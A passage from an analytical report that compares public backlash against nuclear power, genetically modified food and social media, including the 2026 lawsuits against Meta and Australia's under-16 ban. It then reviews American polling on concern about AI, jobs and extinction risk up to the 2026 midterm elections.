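The three questions differ, so answers can be compared only within the same question. The fall between 2015 and 2019 fits the election scandals, but the question also covers Apple and Amazon, and it is impossible to tell which event mattered from readings four years apart. The fall came before all the child-related laws listed in the table. Teenagers' views also depended on whom they were asked about. In 2025, only 14% thought social media was mostly bad for them personally.

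### Haugen's documents

Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, copied thousands of pages of the company's internal research and gave them to the *Wall Street Journal*, which began publishing stories in September 2021. On one slide from 2019, researchers wrote that Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Haugen testified before a Senate subcommittee on October 5.

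Facebook answered that the figure applied only to girls who already had such problems, and that on 11 of 12 issues, including loneliness and sadness, more of the girls who struggled said Instagram helped than said it harmed. The objection was reasonable, because the researchers had asked teenagers what they thought had affected them, which does not measure cause. Politically, however, it mattered more that the company had done such research and kept it private. Critics could now argue that Facebook had known about the harm, so in Deborah Stone's terms the story changed from an accident of growing up with phones to something close to intent.

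Parents had already begun to blame the companies by name. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old in London, died by suicide in November 2017 after viewing large amounts of material about self-harm on Instagram and Pinterest. Her father spoke publicly about her death in 2019, and in 2022 a coroner ruled that the material had contributed to it. Within weeks of Haugen's testimony, a group of American attorneys general announced an investigation of Instagram. It led to lawsuits in October 2023 accusing Meta of deliberately designing features that addict children and hiding the danger. According to The Malta Independent's *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states* (2026), the states also alleged that Meta had routinely collected data on children under 13 without their parents' consent, which a 1998 federal law forbids.

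### Many hearings, few laws

In January 2024 Zuckerberg testified to Congress for the eighth time. Parents at the hearing held photographs of their dead children, and he stood up, turned to face them and apologized. No general law on privacy or on children's use of social media followed.

The two main attempts failed in different ways. In 2022 a House committee voted 53 to 2 for a national privacy law, but California politicians, including the House speaker, Nancy Pelosi, objected that it would override their state's stronger law. The Kids Online Safety Act would have required platforms to take reasonable care to prevent harms to minors, such as eating disorders. The Senate passed it by 91 to 3 in July 2024, but House leaders never held a vote. Some thought it threatened free speech. Civil liberties groups agreed, and feared that officials would use it to push lawful material about gay and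 transgender people off the internet.

The parties also disagreed about what the platforms were doing wrong. Many Republicans complained that they removed too much content, and many Democrats that they removed too little, so both sides attacked Section 230 but wanted opposite changes. Meta spent about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024. Hearings continued while bills stalled, as Baumgartner and colleagues would expect, because a single committee chair can call a hearing. Congress did pass narrower laws against sites that facilitate sex trafficking (2018), TikTok's Chinese ownership (2024) and posting intimate images without consent (2025).

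State attorneys general did not need new laws, because consumer protection statutes already prohibited deception. State legislatures had a harder time because federal judges blocked California's design rules and Arkansas's parental consent requirement on free-speech grounds. Britain and the European Union, where the First Amendment does not apply, could write broad duties for platforms into law.

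### Does social media harm adolescents?

The share of American adolescents who reported a major depressive episode in the past year rose from about 8% in 2010 to about 20% in 2021. Smartphones and Instagram spread over the same years. Twenge, Joiner and colleagues (2018) analyzed surveys of more than 500,000 American adolescents and found that those who spent more time on screens were more likely to report symptoms of depression. This is weak evidence that screens caused the rise, because many other things also changed after 2010, and unhappiness may lead teenagers to spend more time on their phones.

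In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, Orben and Przybylski (2019) showed how much the measured link depends on which survey questions researchers count as well-being or technology use and which other factors they adjust for. They ran tens of thousands of defensible combinations of these choices on surveys of 355,358 adolescents. Technology use explained at most 0.4% of the differences in well-being, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. In one of the surveys, wearing glasses had a stronger negative association with well-being than technology use did.

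Twenge and the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, with two colleagues, replied in 2022 with a similar analysis of the same surveys that separated social media from television and other screens, and girls from boys. For girls, the correlation between social media use and poor mental health was roughly 0.2, which would explain about 4% of the differences in their mental health, ten times the earlier estimate. Both results can be right, because averaging girls with boys and social media with television hides a stronger link in one group. Neither analysis shows whether social media use causes poor mental health or the other way around.

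*Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) came closer to testing whether social media causes harm. Facebook opened to colleges in stages between 2004 and 2006, so the study could compare changes in students' mental health at colleges that had it with changes at colleges that did not. Facebook's arrival raised an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, a small average effect. This design also captures harm to a whole social circle, which most experiments miss because they ask one person to quit while their friends stay on. But the students were mostly adults, and Facebook in 2005 had no endless stream of recommended videos.

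Experiments gave mixed results. Ferguson (2024) combined 27 of them and found an average effect indistinguishable from zero. Haidt and Zach Rausch objected that many lasted only a few days, long enough for people to miss the apps but perhaps too short for them to feel better. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2023 that the research did not show that social media changed adolescent health across the population. The same year, the US surgeon general, Vivek Murthy, put the burden of proof on showing safety instead, arguing that nobody could yet say the platforms were safe enough for children.

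In 2025 Capraro and colleagues asked more than 120 researchers from both camps to assess 26 claims. Nearly all who voted agreed that adolescent mental health had declined in several Western countries and that heavy use was associated with attention problems. They also agreed that evidence of causation was limited and evidence for age limits was preliminary. That November, court filings in the American lawsuits revealed an experiment by Meta in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta said it had abandoned the work because the method was flawed.

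### Juries answer a narrower question

The plaintiffs in the 2026 trials did not have to prove that social media harms adolescents in general. In the first Los Angeles case, a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M. said she had become addicted to the apps as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. The questions about YouTube in Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) included whether the company had been negligent in design or operation, whether that negligence was a "substantial factor" in harming her, and whether the company knew or should have known of the danger to minors. In a California civil case, nine of twelve jurors are enough to reach a verdict, and they need only think a claim more likely true than not.

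Her lawyers also had to get round Section 230. They did so by focusing on features such as autoplay, which starts the next video automatically, rather than on what other users had posted, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Critics argue that autoplay harms people only if the videos do, so a suit over design is really a suit over content. In *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), even the technology site Techdirt, a frequent critic of Meta, warned against celebrating the verdicts.

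| Case | Outcome in 2026 |
|---|---|
| New Mexico against Meta, on child safety | In March a jury imposed $375 million. In August a judge added $567 million and a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18. Meta said it would appeal. |
| K.G.M. against Meta and YouTube, Los Angeles | In March a jury awarded $6 million, 70% of it from Meta. Both companies appealed. |
| California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey against Meta, Oakland | In August Meta settled with nearly every state for up to $18 billion, a week into the trial. |
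| First school district chosen for trial | The companies settled. |
| Two teenagers against four companies, Los Angeles | The last company settled on November 2, after jury selection. |

Of the Los Angeles test cases, only K.G.M.'s reached a verdict. Two other young people had settled or dropped their claims before the second trial, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026). The plaintiffs in that trial, girls of 16 and 18, said they had started on YouTube as early as age three. The judge would have let a jury decide whether Snapchat's design had harmed them, but Snap settled too, as Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reported. Companies settle for many reasons, including the cost of losing thousands of similar cases, so the settlements are weak evidence of whether the claims were true.

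Meta admitted no wrongdoing in the states' settlement. ABC7 New York's *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026) lists its main terms: a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18 that only a parent can lift, hidden like counts, and the option of a feed not personalized by an algorithm. Meta will pay over ten years, with each year's payment less than 1% of its 2025 revenue. The changes to the apps resemble what supporters of the Kids Online Safety Act had wanted, but they bind only one company and need a court's approval. The New Mexico judge also restricted Meta's AI chatbots, and parents have separately sued other companies over theirs.

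Fortune (2026) interpreted the New Mexico verdict as a sign of a growing shift in public opinion of social media companies. Pew's figures suggest that most of the shift came earlier, and that juries began to reflect it once plaintiffs found a claim the courts would hear.

### Australia's minimum age

In March 2024 Haidt published *The Anxious Generation*, a best-seller that blamed phones and social media for the decline in young people's mental health and proposed keeping children off social media until 16. The wife of South Australia's premier, Peter Malinauskas, read it and told him to do something. He commissioned a draft law for his state, and by September the national government had promised one for the whole country. More than 140 researchers and other specialists signed a letter calling a ban too blunt. The government introduced its bill on November 21 and received some 15,000 public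 comments in the roughly one day it allowed for them. Parliament had passed the law by November 29. About three-quarters of Australians supported it in polls.

Australia's law barring under-16s from social media took effect on December 10, 2025. Platforms that fail to keep them out face fines of up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents are not punished, according to Reuters' *Factbox-From Australia to Europe, countries move to curb children's social media access* (2026). By mid-January companies had closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. Some children evaded the checks, and by June 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had made strengthening the law a priority (ABC News' *Australia plans to strengthen laws banning children from social media* (2026)).

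Other governments acted before they knew whether Australia's ban had made children happier. In January 2026 Britain's House of Lords voted 261 to 150 for a similar ban, and by June the government had announced one (ABC News, *The UK is banning children's social media use*, 2026). Canada announced an age limit of 16 that month, and the United Arab Emirates announced one of 15. In March Brazil took the milder step of requiring platforms to link the accounts of under-16s to a parent's. By July more than 20 countries had adopted or proposed restrictions, and five had them in force, according to a count by the news agency AFP in Hürriyet Daily News' *Growing list of countries move to ban social media for children*.

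The count includes China, which already controlled the internet tightly, so it overstates Australia's influence. John Perrino of the Internet Society, a nonprofit that promotes an open internet, followed the proposals with colleagues in more than 30 countries. He found that bans drew the headlines, but governments more often preferred rules requiring platforms to build in safety, partly because age checks are technically difficult and bans face legal limits (Perrino, 2026, *The World's Growing Patchwork of Age Bans and What It Reveals*).

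## How long attention took in the three cases, and what the choice of cases hides

The histories of nuclear power, genetic engineering and social media contain many dates from which to calculate the lag before political attention arrived, so they don't give the single figure that people often want when predicting the politics of AI.

### Five dates for each technology

The table uses five dates. The expert warning is the first from scientists or an official body that can reasonably serve as a starting point. The organized objection is the first by residents, workers or customers acting together. The peak is the year when attention was most intense. This is a judgment, because no single count of coverage spans all three technologies. The binding rule is the first law or court ruling that required a whole industry or its regulator to deal with the risk, nationally or across the European Union.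 The large fall is the first year in which orders, approvals or sales dropped steeply. The numbers in parentheses are years since the expert warning.

| Technology and place | Expert warning | Organized objection | Peak of attention | Binding rule | Large fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, US | 1957 | 1962 (5) | 1979 (22) | 1971 (14) | 1975 (18) |
| Nuclear power, US, alternative dates | 1956 | 1956 (0) | 1979 (23) | 1954 (−2) | 1969 (13) |
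| Genetic engineering, EU | 1974 | 1996 (22) | 1999 (25) | 1990 (16) | 1999 (25) |
| Genetic engineering, EU, food only | 1996 | 1996 (0) | 1999 (3) | 1997 (1) | 1998 (2) |
| Social media, US, harm to children | 2011 | 2018 (7) | 2026 (15) | None | None |
| Social media, US, privacy | 2005 | 2006 (1) | 2018 (13) | None | None |

The first nuclear row starts with a government study that estimated the worst reactor accident would kill 3,400 people, followed by Bodega Bay and the Calvert Cliffs ruling. The alternative row starts a year earlier, when the Atomic Energy Commission's own safety advisers doubted the Fermi 1 design and labor unions petitioned against the plant. For the rule, it uses the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which made the Atomic Energy Commission both promoter and regulator of nuclear power, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Our History*. For the collapse in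 reactor orders, it uses an earlier fall, from 29 in 1967 to 9 in 1969, reported in the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*. Orders then climbed to 42 in 1973, so 1975 is the better date for the collapse. Choosing a third warning as the starting point changes the timing more. In 1969 two scientists at a government weapons laboratory, John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, argued that permitted radiation doses could cause thousands of cancers a year. Counting from that warning, attention peaked after 10 years instead of 22.

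For genetic engineering, the lag depends heavily on which warning we count from. European attention peaked 25 years after the scientists' letter of 1974, but that letter was about laboratory microbes and the later dispute was about food. The laboratory scare took three years to go from the letter to the congressional hearings of 1977. A warning about food came in March 1996, when researchers reported that a soybean carrying a Brazil nut gene could set off nut allergies, and the British press campaign peaked three years later.

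Social media also had separate disputes. A 2005 study of Carnegie Mellon students' Facebook profiles warned about privacy, and users protested against News Feed the next year. Pediatricians warned about depression in 2011, and in January 2018 child-health specialists and advocacy groups jointly asked Facebook to withdraw a messaging app for children under 13. The 2026 peak is provisional, and using the year of Haugen's testimony instead would give a lag of 10 years. The "None" for rules leaves out narrow federal laws on particular kinds of content. Britain's Online Safety Act came 12 years after the 2011 warning, and Australia's age limit came 13 years after it.

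Bauer (1995), in *Resistance to new technology*, made an early attempt to measure the time from first commercial use to public controversy, mostly for Europe. He got about 20 years for nuclear power, 12 to 15 for computing and 8 to 10 for biotechnology, and took the shrinking gap as a sign that the public was becoming more sensitive. Social media continues the trend if its controversy began with the News Feed protest, two years after Facebook's launch, but breaks it if the controversy began with Cambridge Analytica, 14 years after the launch.

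Nobody can be sure that attention has peaked until it has been falling for years, as Bauer's own figures illustrate. In his counts, German press coverage of biotechnology peaked in 1989 and British coverage reached its highest point so far in 1992. He expected British coverage to keep rising and called biotechnology "the great unknown", since it had not yet brought out crowds. His book appeared a year before the first genetically modified soybeans arrived in Europe.

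The order of events is more reliable than the lags. In the nuclear and genetic cases, a binding rule came before the peak of attention under either set of dates, so public uproar did not first produce regulation. Reactor orders also fell before the uproar. American utilities had nearly stopped ordering reactors four years before Three Mile Island, and the U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017) suggests this was partly because they had bought their plants in a short rush, with very little information about what the first ones cost to build and run.

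### What the cases share

Political attention did not require an injured person. Parents of dead teenagers did much to change the politics of social media, but nobody died at Three Mile Island, and investigators never confirmed that modified food had made anybody ill. It also did not require a visible object like a reactor, since modified soy looked like any other soy.

Distrust is a weaker explanation than it seems. Americans' trust in technology companies fell during the disputes over social media, and opposition to modified food in Europe did not track the spread of mad cow disease.

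In each dispute, people had someone to blame (a utility and its regulator, Monsanto, or Meta) and allies who were already organized (environmental groups, Greenpeace, or state attorneys general). But the same companies and many of the same allies were present in places where little happened. Whether objectors had a venue open to them explains more of the differences between places, such as West Germany and France for nuclear power, or Europe and the United States for modified crops. It also helps explain the timing for social networks, since lawsuits over injured children failed until judges accepted claims about design. It doesn't explain why people were angry in the first place, and these comparisons include only technologies that people fought over.

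### Disputes that stayed small

A researcher who studies only conflicts cannot tell which of their features caused them, since quiet cases may have the same features. *To Act or Not to Act* deals with this by following 20 American communities that faced controversial proposals for large energy projects, whether or not opposition followed. Opposition movements formed in only 10 of them, and the character of the community predicted where they formed better than the size of the threat did.

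Alarms about technology are also far more common than lasting disputes. A team led by Edward Lawless found more than 200 episodes between the Second World War and the 1970s in which news about a technology worried part of the American public. Few people now remember most of them. The sociologist Allan Mazur later checked how 31 of the health alarms had turned out. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, 18 were valid and 13 were not, and the amount of coverage did not indicate which were valid. The speed at which attention arrived is therefore not a measure of how serious the danger was.

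Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at scales up to about 100 nanometers, where familiar substances can behave in new ways, is the best-documented case of a conflict that experts expected but that did not happen. Pincock's *Avoiding a nanotech backlash* reported that in September 2004 the British think tank Demos warned that makers of nanotechnology risked the kind of backlash seed companies had met. Two years later, members of a US House committee wanted to keep nanotechnology from getting its own version of the "frankenfood" label, according to MIT Technology Review's *Good News No Nano News* (2006).

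By 2011 the backlash against nanotechnology had not come. Pidgeon, Harthorn and Satterfield (2011), in *Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions and Communication*, reviewed the research and described it as, for the time being, an attenuated hazard, Kasperson and colleagues' term for a risk that draws little notice. The United States had spent more than $14 billion on a national program since 2000, yet across 11 surveys in North America, Europe and Japan, more than half of respondents said they knew nothing at all about nanotechnology. In seven of nine surveys, respondents judged that the benefits outweighed the risks, although on average 44% were unsure. British and American newspapers had published very little about the risks, and most of that came from scientists, whereas campaigners had led the attack on genetically modified food.

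Nanotechnology lacked an accident, a scandal, or a company identified with it as Monsanto was with modified seed. In *No Objections to Nano?*, Priest saw calls for regulation and isolated protests, but little collective will behind them. But Europe had the same supermarkets, campaign groups and regulators that had stopped modified food a few years earlier, so an open venue and available allies were not enough by themselves.

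Nanotechnology may also have drawn little controversy because of the earlier dispute over genetically modified food. Officials had that dispute in mind and consulted the public early, and environmental groups stayed in the discussion instead of campaigning from outside. The products may instead have mattered less to people. One case is not enough to tell these explanations apart. Some studies found that people were warier of nanotechnology in food than of nanotechnology in general, so a different first product might have changed the outcome.

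In Bauer's view, computing caused little controversy for a different reason. A country has to accept or reject nuclear power, but people could choose how much computing to let into their lives, so their objections were scattered. The harms, such as sore wrists and lost privacy, were common but small. The main exception in Europe was West Germany, where the state was imposing a census and a computer-readable identity card on everyone, and both became major issues in the 1980s. Social media also looked like a matter of choice, until parents argued that a teenager whose friends were all on Instagram could not really opt out.

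### Has any technology met a broad backlash before?

The political commentator Dan Schnur argues in AllSides' *When Americans Get Nervous About the Future* (2026) that worry about AI's harms outweighs excitement about it, and that this has "never happened before". He finds no widespread populist revolt against the telephone, the camera, television or the early internet, and considers the Luddites, who broke machines in early industrial England, too isolated to count.

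His list has the opposite fault from a list of famous conflicts, because it consists mostly of devices that people bought for themselves and liked. It leaves out nuclear power, as well as modified food, which set off a mass petition in Austria. The largest example it leaves out is the movement to freeze nuclear arms, which had broad support, although it opposed weapons and not a consumer product. In June 1982 an estimated one million people marched for a freeze in New York, according to *Freeze AI!* (Lovely, 2026). Freeze measures then passed almost everywhere they were on the ballot, in votes open to about a third of the American electorate.

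The economist Paul Krugman, in *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, compares AI only with earlier information technology. He cites surveys in which Americans were very positive about computers in 1999 and about technology companies in 2015. The public was also enthusiastic about nuclear electricity at first. On this evidence, hostility to a technology is not new, but this much hostility so soon after a technology reaches the public is unusual, at least in the United States. In several Asian countries, most people say AI products excite them.

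### Lessons people have drawn for AI

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, argued in his 2023 book *The Coming Wave* that useful general technologies always spread eventually and that refusing them has almost never worked. Critics list exceptions. In a September thread, Aaron Thierry (2026) named human cloning, blinding laser weapons, and the American supersonic airliner, whose funding Congress cut in 1971. Sweden gave up a nuclear weapons program in 1968 as opposition to it spread. In 2021, Harvard researchers shelved a test flight for an experiment on dimming sunlight, about a month after Sámi and Swedish environmental groups wrote to object.

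These lists prove that societies can refuse a technology, but they are much weaker evidence that activism is the reason. The airliner was also over budget, and Swedish leaders doubted that a small arsenal would deter anyone. A protest's influence is how much it changed the chance of the outcome, and historians can't observe what would have happened without it. The lists also leave out campaigns that failed, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate.

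Lovely draws a more specific lesson from the nuclear freeze. Randall Forsberg, a defense analyst, published a four-page proposal in 1980 that asked both superpowers to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. It was simple enough for a ballot and did not require one side to disarm first. That year 59% of voters backed it in three Massachusetts districts that Ronald Reagan carried. The march came about two years after the proposal but 37 years after Hiroshima, so the response can look fast or slow depending on the starting date.

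In *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, Rothman (2026) rejects the model and repeats the columnist Charles Krauthammer's verdict that the freeze was "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". Congress never made the freeze binding, but Reagan softened his language and in 1987 signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles. Historians dispute how much the movement contributed.

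The main objection to these comparisons is that AI is already too useful and too profitable. Pinero De Plaza (2026) argues in *AI is already here* that societies seldom negotiate a technology's terms before it is part of daily life. Lovely, who wants a freeze, concedes that people took up ChatGPT faster than any earlier consumer software. Reactors had a few dozen buyers, and a handful of supermarket chains could take modified food off British shelves, but no group of buyers that small could take AI off the market.

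Profit alone has not always protected a technology. In 2010 the German government extended the lives of its reactors, a decision that would have earned their owners an estimated €73 billion, but it reversed the extension the next year after the Fukushima disaster in Japan. Wide everyday use may protect a technology more than profit does. Social media is the closest of the three cases to AI in this respect, and public anger at it has led to age limits, design changes and very large penalties, but not to a large fall in use.

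## What surveys and counts of news coverage show about concern over AI

People can use a technology every day and still grow more suspicious of it, as many did with Facebook. In Gallup's yearly survey with Bentley University, 70% of Americans called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI in 2026, up from 64% two years earlier (*Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026). Americans grew calmer about AI until 2025, but in 2026 opinion returned to about where it had been in 2023, which suggests that unfamiliarity isn't the only reason AI alarms them.

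### General concern rose in 2023 and then levelled off

Comparable long-run data on public opinion of AI is rare, as Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) warns, but Pew Research Center has one of the better American series. Since 2021 it has asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table gives the percentage who were more concerned than excited, from Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

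| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Nearly all of the rise came between the interviews of December 2022 and those of summer 2023. ChatGPT came out about two weeks before the first round, and the open letter asking for a pause, the screenwriters' strike and the one-sentence warning about extinction came between the two. By then, hardly any Americans had lost a job to AI or paid a higher electricity bill because of it, so the largest rise in general concern came before most of the specific complaints. The survey cannot show which of these events raised concern, or whether people were simply reacting to the software itself.

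The total has been flat since then, but between 2023 and 2026 concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. Each age group is a fraction of the 3,488 people Pew interviewed in June 2026, so a single year's figure for one group could be off by several points. But the older group's figure fell three times in a row, which would seldom happen by chance. The share of adults under 30 who were more excited than concerned also fell, from a quarter in 2021 to 11% in 2026.

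The Bentley-Gallup survey asks whether AI does more harm than good, while Pew asks how people feel about it. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Negative views therefore rose sharply in the latest year but were almost unchanged from 2023. The latest increase occurred in every age group. Gallup found the steepest rise among the youngest adults, of whom 27% saw more harm than good in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Because Pew and Gallup both found that young adults had become more negative, this is the best-supported change in American opinion of AI since 2023.

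A third series, from Quinnipiac University, covers a shorter period. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026.

### Whether worry about jobs rose faster

All three pollsters also ask about jobs, so readers can compare general and specific concern within each survey. Pew asks whether AI will mean fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years, Gallup asks about the next ten years, and Quinnipiac asks about job opportunities. The table gives percentages at the start and end of each period.

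| Survey and group | Period | General concern or harm | Fewer jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, all adults | 2024 to 2026 | 51 to 52 | 64 to 71 |
| Pew, ages 18–29 | 2024 to 2026 | 39 to 55 | 61 to 73 |
| Bentley–Gallup, all adults | 2025 to 2026 | 31 to 39 | 73 to 79 |
| Bentley–Gallup, ages 18–29 | 2025 to 2026 | 36 to 47 | 62 to 75 |
| Quinnipiac, all adults | 2025 to 2026 | 44 to 55 | 56 to 70 |

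Worry about jobs grew faster than general worry in three of the five rows and more slowly in the other two. Only in the first row did worry about jobs clearly rise while general worry stayed flat, and among young adults in the same survey general worry grew more. Agreement also has less room to rise on questions where it is already at 70%. This evidence suggests that both kinds of worry grew together in 2025 and 2026, mostly among the young, rather than worry about jobs replacing general worry.

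Data from a year earlier fit the idea of a shift toward specific worries even less well. The British polling company YouGov (2025) found that the share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025. Over roughly the same period, the share of workers who thought AI would reduce jobs in their own industry fell from 48% to 31%, which YouGov treated as a real shift in workers' thinking. The share worried about losing their own job or hours stayed at about 35%, where it had been since July 2023.

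YouGov also asked about narrower harms in March and June 2025. The share who were very concerned rose from 58% to 63% for misleading fake video and audio, from 45% to 50% for dependence on technology, from 44% to 49% for the loss of human creativity and from 41% to 46% for less face-to-face contact. Since these four unrelated worries each rose by five points in three months, the cause was probably a general change in mood rather than four separate discoveries of harm.

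Expecting job losses is also very different from having a grievance. Most Americans think AI will reduce the number of jobs in the country, but far fewer think they will lose their own. Since 2017 Gallup has asked workers whether they worry that technology will make their job obsolete. The share who did was 13% in 2017, 17% in 2019 and 15% in 2021, according to Gallup (2023) and Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Technology Making Their Jobs Obsolete* (2023). It rose to 22% in 2023, while workers' other job worries held steady, and was 20% in 2025. Saad reported 27% for August 2026, the highest yet.

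Younger workers are more worried in this poll too. *民调：超四分之一美国人担心因科技发展而失去工作* (2026), the Russian state news agency Sputnik's Chinese-language summary of the Gallup poll, reports that 34% of workers aged 18 to 44 fear losing their jobs to technology, compared with 19% of older workers. It also reports that 24% of workers feared being laid off and 33% feared a cut in benefits, so obsolescence is now an ordinary worry among workers. Gallup interviewed 1,200 adults, only some of whom had jobs, so the true rise over the year could be a few points smaller or larger than the seven points reported.

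The share of people who are worried falls further when pollsters ask for a definite forecast. In most surveys between 2023 and early 2026, about 3% to 4% of workers thought their job was very likely to disappear within five years because of new technology, according to Gallup (2026). The same study found that using AI made people more anxious about losing their jobs, except where managers ran the workplace well. In YouGov's data, by contrast, Americans who used AI at least weekly were much more hopeful than others about its effect on society, with 51% expecting a positive effect and 27% a negative one. Both findings can be true, since people who see how much the software can do may admire it and also fear it.

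Workers also resist AI for reasons other than job loss. Many who avoided it told Gallup in February 2026 that they preferred to do without it, objected to it on ethical grounds or worried about data privacy (Sanders, 2026). Few of these surveys include a question about whom people blame, and the closest they have is a question about trust. In the Bentley survey, 27% of Americans trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier but still above the figures for 2023 and 2024. Among adults under 30, the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41% over the same year.

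### Fear of extinction

People have continued to worry about catastrophic risk from AI as specific complaints have multiplied. In April 2023, a YouGov poll found 46% of Americans very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. The share was 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June 2025, when 16% were very concerned. YouGov surveyed roughly 1,100 people for each of the 2025 polls, with a margin of error of about four points, so the six-point rise between them is only just larger than chance could produce. The safest reading is that a large minority has held this fear since 2023, with some ups and downs. These figures predate the warnings of September 2026.

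How many people seem to fear extinction depends on the question. People may say they are somewhat concerned about a terrible outcome even if they think it improbable, so polls that ask whether extinction is likely get lower figures. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the American magazine The Argument, conducted from May 29 to June 3, 2026. In it, 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI.

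### Very few people put AI first

The same voters also chose their two most important issues, and 6% chose AI. Of the whole sample, 27% thought extinction likely, and 25% thought it likely but did not choose AI. That leaves about 2%, or some 60 of the 3,008 people, who thought extinction likely and chose AI. Because the published figures are rounded, the true share could be between about 1% and 3%.

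People who thought AI was likely to cause human extinction were only slightly more likely than others to rank it as a leading political issue. About one in fourteen of them put AI in their top two issues (2% of all respondents out of 27%), compared with roughly one in eighteen of everyone else (4% out of 73%). These rates are calculated from rounded percentages.

Jain thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see an effect on their own lives, and that opinion could then move quickly. He cites abortion as a precedent. Ending the constitutional right to it was unpopular before the Supreme Court did so in 2022, but he thinks the polls did not show how much it would hurt Republicans until it happened. He also notes that voters in the AI poll opposed a ban on automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI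 so far.

Other explanations fit the numbers too. Voters may have called extinction likely without thinking much about it, or they may believe that no government could prevent it. The title's "don't care" is too strong, because it would include a voter who ranked AI third. In Wlezien's terms, such voters may see AI as a serious problem but give it little importance as an issue.

AI comes up even less often when Gallup asks people to name the country's most important problem. Gallup counts such answers under "advancement of computers/technology", which reached 1% in December and April and stayed below half a percent in the other seven months between November 2025 and July 2026, according to Gallup (2026) and the company's July figures (2026). In July, when Gallup interviewed 1,200 adults, that was fewer than six people. The most common answers were the government and poor leadership (28%),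 immigration (12%), and the economy and the cost of living (11% each).

The way Gallup sorts answers hides some of the concern about AI. A worker who fears losing a job to software may say "jobs", and Gallup would count that under unemployment. Ruth's complaint about her electricity bill would probably go under the cost of living. The more specific a grievance about AI becomes, the less likely Gallup is to count it as one about AI. But few of these answers can be hidden under unemployment, because only 1% to 3% of Americans named it in any month of 2026 up to July.

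Other pollsters found much the same before the midterms. In Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines* (2026), a May 2026 survey of 1,500 likely voters in closely fought congressional districts, 1% chose AI as their one top priority for Congress. Housing also got 1%, and the war with Iran got 2%. In July, Pew asked registered voters to name in their own words the one issue they most wanted local candidates for Congress to discuss. Pew Research Center's *Economic issues are top of mind for voters in the midterms* (2026) lists the answers that at least 4% gave, and AI is not among them.

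The autumn polls allowed people to rate several issues highly, and the economy led those as well, including the Gallup ratings that Saad described. Khatib (2026), in *Key Issues Shaping American Voters’ Choices*, reports that 50% of registered voters called the economy "extremely important", and the same share said so of healthcare. Pew used "very important" instead, and 84% chose that answer for the economy, according to Hartig (2026), in *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*. The difference in wording may not explain the whole 34-point gap, but it means that AI's rating in one poll can't be meaningfully compared with the economy's in another.

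Concern about prices also crowded out other subjects to an unusual degree. Inflation had been Americans' top issue for four years, and YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans' top issue* (2026) reported that the share naming it reached a new high in October. Official figures cited by Khatib show that energy cost 20.4% more in September than a year before. This partly explains AI's low rank in 2026. AI might have ranked higher in a year with less worry about prices, even if people's opinions of it had been the same.

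### What voters said had decided their vote

*Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) compares the main polls on how much AI mattered in the November 3 election, and their results differ widely. In NBC News's exit poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centers crucial to their choice for Congress, and another 33% called them a major factor. In the Associated Press survey of voters, about one in four called AI data centers crucial. But in a national poll of 1,952 registered voters on October 29, which the company TrueDot.ai ran and OpenAI paid for, only 3% named data centers as the most important issue in their vote, placing them 14th of 15 issues.

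OpenAI needs data centers, so it has an obvious interest in a low number, but the pollsters also asked different questions. The table lists the 2026 results by size.

| People and date | Question | Share for AI or data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Adults, July | Name the country's most important problem | Under 0.5% |
| Likely voters in close districts, May | Pick the top priority for Congress | 1% |
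| Registered voters, October 29 | Pick the most important issue in your vote (data centers) | 3% |
| Registered voters, May to June | Pick your top two issues (AI) | 6% |
| Registered voters, October 29 | Say what Washington should prioritize in 2027 (data centers) | 10% |
| Voters, November (NBC) | Call AI and data centers a crucial factor | 23% |
| Voters, November (NBC) | Call them a crucial or major factor | 56% |

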